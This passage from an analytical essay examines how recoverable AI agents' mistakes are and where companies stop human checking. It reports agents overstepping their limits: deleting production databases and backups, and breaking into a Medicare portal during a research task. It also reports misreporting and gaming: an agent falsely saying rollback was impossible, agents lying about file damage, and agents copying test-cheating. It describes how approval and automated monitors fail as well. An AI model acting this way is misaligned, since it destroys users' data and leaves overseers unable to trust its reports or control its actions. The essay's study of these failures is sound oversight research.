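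The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. So if a company recovers its data after a week, the original entry may still describe the data as lost.

Researchers have collected better data on one kind of mistake. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly bug reports on GitHub. They assessed recovery and noticing in the 207 reports that described actual harm or a working attack, wherever the report gave enough information:

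| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or not at all 40% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, lied 11% |

A 40% rate of permanent loss is surprisingly high for software, where people have good tools for undoing mistakes. One reason may be that 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, such as deleted personal documents or leaked passwords, which the project's version control doesn't protect. People are also more likely to report a mistake if they lost something, so the true rate of permanent loss is probably lower.

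The figures on noticing are probably biased in the opposite direction. People can't report mistakes they never notice, and the 8% comes from security researchers who reported problems the affected users had missed. So the real share of unnoticed mistakes could be much larger.

Undo tools often do less than their users expect. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using agents' recovery tools on real work. Recovery failed in 45 and was partial in 54, so at most 29 users, or 23%, got everything back. One user of Aider, a coding agent, undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started. People rarely write a bug report about an undo that worked, so these tools must succeed more often than 23% of the time.

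### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything, but the agent could still change the production database, and it deleted the database. The loss was soon discovered because an empty database is hard to overlook.

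The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The mistake was easier to undo than it appeared, but if Lemkin had believed the agent and started over, the loss would have been permanent in practice.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, calls the case "real data loss", although the data was recovered. Someone counting data losses from such descriptions would group it with a database that was never restored.

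In two cases from 2026, by contrast, the owners' backups disappeared along with the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares them with the Replit case. In February, a coding agent was helping to move the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free courses on data. Working from an outdated record of what was in use, it deleted the production database and the automatic snapshots that Amazon's cloud service had made of it. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot that customers couldn't see, and the data came back a day later.

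In April, an agent at the software company PocketOS was working on a staging system, a copy used for testing. It used an access token with much wider permissions than the task required, and deleted the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data from its own backups and later added a delay before deletions take effect.

Railway's delay is the same kind of change as holding a bank payment for 24 hours. Replit also made mistakes easier to undo by separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback. It now gives customers on one plan seven days of history for a production database (*Data recovery*). That is plenty for restoring a database that has been emptied, but it may be too little for correcting a wrong price that nobody notices for two weeks.

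In all three cases, as Kaya and colleagues note, a layer that the agent couldn't reach saved the data. A backup within the agent's reach offers much less protection. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database during a year, and an unrelated fault has a 1% chance of making the backup useless. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If the action that deletes the database always deletes the backup too, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 100.

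The same cases also complicate the idea that people hand over tasks according to how easily they can undo mistakes, because a company can choose tasks this way and still expose itself to mistakes it can't undo. Nobody asked these agents to delete a production database. Their users had given them software development, a migration and some work on a test system, and mistakes in at least the first and last look fairly easy to undo. But the agents' permissions also covered actions that their users couldn't undo.

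Kaya and colleagues also tested what determines the damage by giving small AI models routine jobs in nine kinds of database. They counted data as lost only if the database's own tools couldn't restore it. With default settings, models lost protected data in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes a table, but in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with loss rates ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

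These percentages don't apply directly to companies. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers had cleared a log that might have restored some of the data in MySQL. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent lost only a backup copy of one table, which it had often deleted while tidying up or freeing space. That is a smaller loss, but it can leave a company without a backup when it needs one.

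Narrower permissions helped less than the PocketOS case might suggest. On four of the databases, restricted accounts hardly reduced the loss of original data because they still let the agent delete individual rows. They mainly stopped it from deleting the backup copy. Proper backups did better. When the researchers scripted typical mistakes on four databases, the minimum backup each vendor recommends reversed every loss of protected data.

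### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

An older case shows how quickly automated mistakes can add up. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without a person approving each trade. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI in today's sense. On August 1, 2012, one of Knight's eight servers was still running old code after an update. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

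Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Once the trades were under way, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers then had the same fault.

The stock exchange cancelled trades in only a handful of the 154 stocks affected, and Knight had to sell what it had bought by mistake. Its engineers could restore the software, but that didn't reverse the trades. If losses had grown steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

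### Twelve weeks at Medicare

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. The agent left a small test file on the server.

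Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government released:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | up to 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
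| September 15 | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach when it later reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so nobody seems to have been watching for it at the time. The agency didn't notice it independently, as often happens with disclosures.

People could delete the test file and repair the portal, but they couldn't make the non-public files unread. The delay didn't worsen that harm the way each minute did at Knight, but it left the weakness open to anyone else who found it, including for about a month after OpenAI knew.

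The AI Incident Database lists the breach under June 18, probably because of the time difference. This date follows the database's dating rule, but a researcher using only the date field couldn't tell that the victim took 84 days to find out.

The case is poor evidence about which tasks people choose to hand over to AI. OpenAI had given the agent a research task, in which a mistake would normally produce a bad report that someone could delete. While working on the task, the agent did something that could not be undone.

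### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who use chatbots for research sometimes file documents that cite court decisions that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, two lawyers relied on ChatGPT and submitted six invented decisions. The chatbot could only suggest text, and a lawyer had to sign the filing, so a person formally approved the mistake. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases, but the two lawyers stood by them for weeks. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He indicated that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline's lawyers raised it.

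Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on such inventions. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and was growing by several a day. At that pace it would have passed 1,000 during 2026. Large firms are also affected. Atherton and McGregor use an emergency bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, to show how to record such a case.

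A citation invented by AI is trivial to remove before a lawyer files the document. Looking up a citation takes about two minutes, so a lawyer who charges $300 an hour could check 20 of them for $200 worth of time and delete any that were invented. After filing, the lawyer has to correct the document, explain the mistake to the judge and perhaps pay a fine and the other side's costs. If all that comes to $10,000, checking saves money on average when more than 2% of unchecked filings would lead to it.

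The records omit nearly all the mistakes that lawyers catch in time. The AI Incident Database includes an invented citation only once it has entered a consequential legal process, such as a court filing. Charlotin's database includes one only if a judge has dealt with it. Neither database can therefore show what share of invented citations reach a court, and a growing count could come from more use of AI, less checking or more alert judges.

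Legal drafting fits quite well with the view that people first give AI the tasks whose mistakes are easy to undo, since lawyers can still correct a draft that AI writes. But the drafts were also easy to check, and many lawyers didn't check them.

### Low recoverability or misplaced confidence

If companies give AI only the tasks whose mistakes they think they can undo, serious incidents should come mostly from cases where they were wrong about that. If they ignore recoverability, many incidents should come from tasks that everyone knew to be irrecoverable. The cases here can be sorted by what people could have expected beforehand:

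| Case | Expected means of recovery | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Rollback | Worked, although the agent had ruled it out |
| DataTalks.Club | Automatic snapshots | Disappeared with the database |
| PocketOS | Backups | Disappeared with the database |
| Knight Capital | Going back to the old code | Made the losses worse |
| Medicare portal | None for files already read | None |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Correction before filing | Nobody checked in time |

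DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Knight Capital seem to have overestimated their ability to recover. In the Replit case, the agent underestimated how much could be recovered. The lawyers in *Mata* trusted the chatbot's answers, so they saw nothing to correct. Only in the Medicare breach was the damage plainly irreversible from the start, and nobody had asked the agent to take the action that caused it.

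Six well-known cases can't establish how common each pattern is, and what the companies believed beforehand is partly guesswork. Even if most reported incidents came from tasks whose recoverability was overestimated, that wouldn't show that companies are bad at judging recoverability. Suppose companies hand over 1,000 tasks that they consider recoverable and are right about 950 of them. They also hand over 10 tasks that they know to be irrecoverable, and each of the 1,010 tasks produces one serious mistake. People undo 950 of the mistakes, which go unreported. Of the remaining 60, 50 come from tasks that the companies had misjudged. Overestimated recoverability would then account for 83% of the reported incidents, even though the companies had judged 95% of the supposedly recoverable tasks correctly.

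A large share of misjudged cases would therefore be mild evidence *for* the recoverability view, because it would suggest that companies mostly avoid tasks whose mistakes they know they can't undo. To measure that share, incident databases would need to record how the company expected to recover before the mistake, whether it had ever tested that method, and whether the method worked. Companies could run such a test before an incident by restoring a backup using only the access they would still have after the agent's worst mistake.

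## Where human checking is dropped first

A company that has tested its backups has less reason to approve everything an AI agent does beforehand. Checking an action before it takes effect is worth the cost if

c < a × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, a is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the check stops, and L is the average loss from an error that nobody stops beforehand. Suppose a check takes a minute of an employee's time, worth $1, the AI errs 5% of the time and the employee stops 80% of the errors. The check then pays for itself only if L is above $25. For an edit to a file, with an L of $2, it would cost more than 12 times what it saves. For a payment with an L of $10,000, it would save $400.

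If companies reason this way, the first tasks where they stop approving actions in advance will be those where mistakes look easy to undo. People will still watch the agent for a while and step in when something goes wrong. Later they may check only a sample of the finished work, or wait for a complaint. Each stage takes less of their attention, but mistakes can do damage for longer before anyone catches them.

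The formula also allows a rival explanation. A lower error rate makes checks less worthwhile too, so people could stop requiring approval wherever AI has become accurate, even if its mistakes are hard to undo.

Some products let users choose which actions need their approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of someone who always lets Claude read their calendar but wants to approve invitations before Claude sends them. This fits the prediction only loosely, because reading a calendar changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.

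### From approving to interrupting

In the study that found 0.8% of agents' actions irreversible, Anthropic also followed whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 used it in over 40%.

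Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when it needs redirection. Someone worried about oversight could instead read it as people no longer checking once they are used to the tool.

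The rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users had stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they caught as many mistakes as before. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows in how many turns it needed correcting.

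Experienced users differ from new ones in other ways. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start, and they may give Claude harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however closely they watch.

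Interruptions matter to the recoverability view because they usually come after some actions have taken effect. Stopping an agent after its third bad edit is almost as good as preventing the edits, because the user can reverse all three, but stopping it after its third wrong payment is much worse than preventing the payments. So watching an agent can replace approving its actions only where people can undo them, as they can in software. Anthropic gives a different reason why software suits this kind of oversight, which is that people can test, compare and review the output before release. That reason is mostly about verifiability, and the study doesn't compare auto-approval for reversible and irreversible actions, a comparison that might separate the two explanations.

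Some evidence also supports the rival explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But better models can't be the only cause. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, those in the top 0.1% of turns, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and the growth was steady instead of jumping with each new model. Habit and trust probably contributed.

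### What approval was worth

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve each of Claude Code's actions. An automated check now reviews actions by default and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a clear case of a company removing human approval based on how easily people can undo the result.

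Users had already been removing human checks much less selectively. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of people who used the command-line version in June had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

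A rule that lets any Python program run without approval allows both renaming a file and deleting a database. Some of these users may have been working in isolated copies, where mistakes could do little harm. The others seem to have dropped approval for everything at once, as in Huang and colleagues' model, where a small change can move a worker from careful checking to none. That counts against the prediction that people give up approval for the safest actions first.

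Human checking may not have offered much protection. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw, but most of those were presumably harmless. To test whether people would catch a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%.

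Requiring approval from both a person and the automated check would hardly have helped. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

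The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. With d at 0.05 instead of 0.8 in the formula at the start of this section, a $1 check on work with a 5% error rate pays only if L is above $400. So when people have to approve many requests, approval stops being worthwhile even for actions that are fairly hard to undo.

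People look more closely at larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. They probably rejected many of the plans because they wanted something else, not because the plans were mistaken. Even so, reading one plan may give a user more control than clicking "approve" 60 times.

### A second model in place of a person

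Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, has made a similar change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small, fast model that reviews the main agent's actions before they run. Its central rule is to be more lenient when less is at stake. It also checks whether the user's request justifies the action, and it can open files to determine what a program would do.

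Most actions never reach the reviewer, because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sealed-off environment. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The main agent then gets an explanation and often finds a safer way to continue, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

Gomes and McPeak's reason for the change is that people stop reading carefully after enough requests, which matches Anthropic's experiment. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of the company's own work, plus invented cases of agents reading passwords or changing live data. They don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed.

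Replacing a person with a second model changes what kinds of mistakes get through. A tired employee approves harmful actions more or less at random, so the next employee may well stop an action the first would have approved, whereas a model may approve it every time. Gomes and McPeak regard varying answers to the same case as a defect and work to remove them. Consistency makes the model easier to test, but an action it wrongly classifies as safe will then go through for every customer.

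### Attention as the scarce input

People drop checks partly because they have no time for them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

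The average hides large differences between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, takes these figures from the report:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who read for ten of them would get through about 2% of the text. Much of what an agent writes is notes and intermediate results, so nobody needs to read all of it, but checking takes longer than reading.

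Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Without that waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast. Much of the waiting has nothing to do with approval, because people also take breaks and need time to decide what they want next. Still, a company that pays for agents has a strong reason to remove as many of the agents' questions as it can.

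A company should remove human checks where the answer matters least, but agents make this hard to judge. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as others do with a bleeding finger. An employee who gets 50 requests that sound equally urgent can't give extra care to the ones for irreversible actions without reading them all.

Employees respond by managing agents instead of following their work. The share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents, such as building tools to track what they are doing, rose from 10% to 22%. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the programmer and writer Addy Osmani calls the furthest stage "management by exception", where agents work through a queue of tasks and people step in only when something fails, which works only if somebody notices the failure.

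### When the review queue is full

A shortage of reviewers can also change which cases they see. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service such as content moderation, in which AI either decides a case alone or sends it to a team of people. Each case has a risk score between 0 and 1. Sending a case to a person costs the review itself, plus the delay it causes for the cases behind it. The cheapest policy is to send a case to a person only if

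expected cost of an AI mistake ≥ cost of the review + cost of the delay

When the queue is short, one more review delays hardly anyone. As the queue grows, each review delays more people, so a case has to be riskier to justify a person's time. Wang and Rachev prove that this risk threshold never falls as the queue gets longer.

The effect can be large. In their simulation, an AI decision with risk score s has an expected cost of 50s², a review costs 2, and most cases have low scores. With those values, the rule gives the following shares:

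| Cost of the delay | Cases that people review | The same, if AI mistakes cost twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 80% |
| 3 | 39% | 60% |
| 8 | 17% | 39% |
| 16 | 4% | 20% |

In the last column, the AI has become less reliable, perhaps because the cases have changed. People should then review more cases at any given cost of delay. But the extra reviews lengthen the queue and raise that cost, so the team can end up reviewing fewer cases when the AI is making more mistakes. Wang and Rachev rule this out only by assuming that the extra risk increases reviewing more than the longer queue reduces it.

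In this model, cases where mistakes do little harm lose human review first, as the recoverability view predicts. But the order depends on the expected harm, which combines how likely a mistake is, how severe it would be, and how easily people could undo it. The number of cases people review depends on staffing, so a case that got a human review on Monday may not get one on Friday, even though its mistakes are no easier to undo.

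No review policy works once risky cases arrive faster than people can check them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 cases an hour and considers 80 of them too risky for AI alone, but its team can review only 60. Unless the company hires more reviewers or accepts fewer cases, either the backlog will keep growing by 20 cases an hour or AI will decide some of the 80 alone.

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If reviewers tire the way Anthropic's testers did, a full queue leads them to review fewer cases and miss more errors in those they do review.

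### Fewer checks, fewer visible mistakes

Less checking lowers the detection rate, q, so the average mistake costs more. Suppose a caught error costs $50 to repair (R) and a missed one does $5,000 of harm (H). Handing a task to AI saves $40, but AI makes five more errors per hundred tasks than a person would. The table shows what happens if the company checks less and catches half the errors instead of 90%.

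| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per error (L) | $545 | $2,525 |
| Extra losses per task | $27.25 | $126.25 |
| Result per task after the $40 saving | $12.75 gain | $86.25 loss |
| Extra errors caught per 100 tasks | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of repairing them | $225 | $125 |

The company loses money by handing the task to AI if it catches fewer than about 85% of errors. Checking less also saves some staff time, but that time would have to be worth more than $86 per task to make up for the loss.

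A manager who sees only the last two rows would conclude the opposite, because known errors and the repair bill have both fallen by almost half, as if the AI had improved. The manager would then naturally check even less. The extra harm comes from the two additional errors per hundred tasks that nobody catches. It may appear months later as a lost customer or a failed audit, and the company may not connect it with the AI.

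There is no direct evidence of how often companies go through this cycle, and revert rates like those He and colleagues measured can't reveal it.

A company can measure q with little effort, though, by planting 20 known mistakes among the AI's outputs and counting how many its staff find. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands used this method. Suppose q is either 0.9 or 0.5, and the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. If the company concludes that q is 0.9 when staff find 15 or more and 0.5 when they find fewer, it will be right about 98% of the time.

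### How reversible mistakes become lasting

People who decide to leave an action unchecked usually think about one mistake at a time. But mistakes that are easy to undo individually can become hard to undo together when later work depends on them, many agents make the same one, or nobody remembers how to repair them.

A mistake can become more expensive to undo as later work comes to depend on it. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet might cost $50 to correct on the day someone enters it. If three more documents start using the figure each week, and each also costs $50 to correct, the repair costs $1,550 after ten weeks. The undo command still works on the original cell, but someone has to correct the other 30 documents by hand.

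There is no sign so far that people at Anthropic are taking back more AI work, as they would eventually have to if unchecked work accumulated faults in this way. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the workforce report, reports that Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. People deleted or reverted agent-written code as often as code written by hand. This is decent evidence against a rapid build-up of faults, although the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and a fault that nobody has found doesn't lead to a reversal. The engineers also produced about five times as many commits as in December 2025, so at an unchanged rate people would have about five times as many reversals to deal with.

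When agents share a flaw, they can make more mistakes at once than staff can quickly correct. Suppose 1,000 agents each process one invoice a day, with a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If the mistakes are independent, staff will have about ten invoices to correct each day, and almost never more than 25. If all the agents have the same flaw and it shows up on one day in a hundred, there are 1,000 mistakes on that day and usually none on the others. The average is the same, but a team that can correct 50 invoices a day would need only a few hours to correct ten mistakes and 20 days to correct 1,000.

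Copies of one model share flaws from the start, but agents can also pick up flaws from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

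Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Having at least one cheating neighbour raised an agent's rate of cheating from 2% to 44%.

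Correcting the record afterwards only partly undid the effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. By normal standards the reviewer had caught the cheats in time, but cheating kept spreading because agents could still read the code. Deleting rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

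Quick warnings worked much better. In small teams without accepted labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 of 80 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 of 80 did. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating on a faulty test is a special kind of mistake, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, may spread less, because copying them doesn't help an agent pass a test. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments show that agents' mistakes needn't be independent, but they don't show how often mistakes spread in companies.

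Sampling finds shared flaws more easily than independent ones. If all 1,000 invoices contain the same visible mistake, a person can find it by looking at any one of them. If ten of the invoices contain independent mistakes instead, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about four times out of five. But somebody has to look at the sample, and a reviewer built on the same model may have the same flaw.

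Repairing a mistake takes someone who understands the work well. A summary of an earlier Anthropic study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, describes engineers who feared that they were losing the expertise they need to supervise Claude because they get less practice. In that study, Anthropic also found that the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human input had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months.

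Hiring could make the problem worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires before the shift and 9% after it. Hochstein argues that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. One company's hiring can't show that this is happening, and the engineers' fears are self-reported. A direct test would be to give people with and without AI assistance the same broken system every year and time the repair. If the repair took longer each year in the assisted group, R would be rising even though the tools for undoing mistakes had stayed the same.

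### What European law ties oversight to

Companies can't always decide where to drop human checks. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and an annex lists the uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission can add uses to the list, and Article 7 gives eleven factors it must consider. These include whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome with the available technical means, and whether a person can override the system's decision.

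Under the article, outcomes that harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easy to correct or reverse. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses a disability benefit, and the refusal harms the applicant's fundamental rights. The Commission can't treat the mistake as easy to reverse, even though the agency can undo the refusal with a few clicks and pay the arrears.

The rule thus protects the person affected. A test based only on whether a decision can technically be reversed could have allowed a scheme like Robodebt, since an official can cancel a debt on a computer. The drawback is that the article partly merges reversibility with severity. A mistake can fall under the exclusion even if it is minor and quickly corrected.

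Article 7 guides the Commission, not companies, and it doesn't specify how much weight each criterion gets. The duty of oversight also depends on the listed use as a whole so, unlike Claude Code's automated check, it doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible steps within a task.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the main general limit is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction doesn't apply if an employee really reviews each decision, though it may still apply if the employee approves 97% of them without reading them. It can be hard for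 an outsider to tell which is happening.

Researchers will have to allow for these laws. If European companies keep people in charge of hiring decisions after 2027, that could be because mistakes in hiring are hard to undo or because the law requires it.

### Where to put the people who are left

If a company can check only a few of its agents' actions, there is a strong case for checking the irreversible ones. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a week, of which 80 are irreversible, and they make mistakes in 1% of each kind. An irreversible mistake costs $5,000 on average, and a reversible one costs $20. Checking an irreversible action then prevents up to $50 of losses on average, compared with up to 20 cents for a reversible one. At two minutes per check, one person could carefully check all 80 in less than three hours a week. With fewer requests to review, that person should also stay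 more alert than Anthropic's testers were after their fiftieth request.

Mistakes in the other 9,920 actions still cost the company about $2,000 a week at $20 each, half as much as the irreversible ones would without any checks. The $20 average also depends on people noticing the mistakes. Suppose they catch 99% of them, each caught mistake costs $10 to repair, and each missed one does $1,010 of harm, which gives the $20 average. If people stop watching and the detection rate falls to 91%, the average loss rises to $100 per mistake. The reversible actions then cost almost $10,000 a week, more than twice as much as the irreversible ones.

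The company also has to know where irreversible actions can occur. The deletion at PocketOS happened during work on a test system, work that nobody would have listed as dangerous. Backups that agents can't reach protect against such surprises better than an extra approval does.

Reversible actions don't need approval in advance, but the company does need to know its detection rate, which it can again measure by planting mistakes. Telling a 99% rate from a 91% rate takes more planted mistakes than telling 90% from 50%, because the rates are closer together. With a hundred planted mistakes, a company that treated four or more misses as a warning would correctly tell 99% from 91% about 98% of the time.
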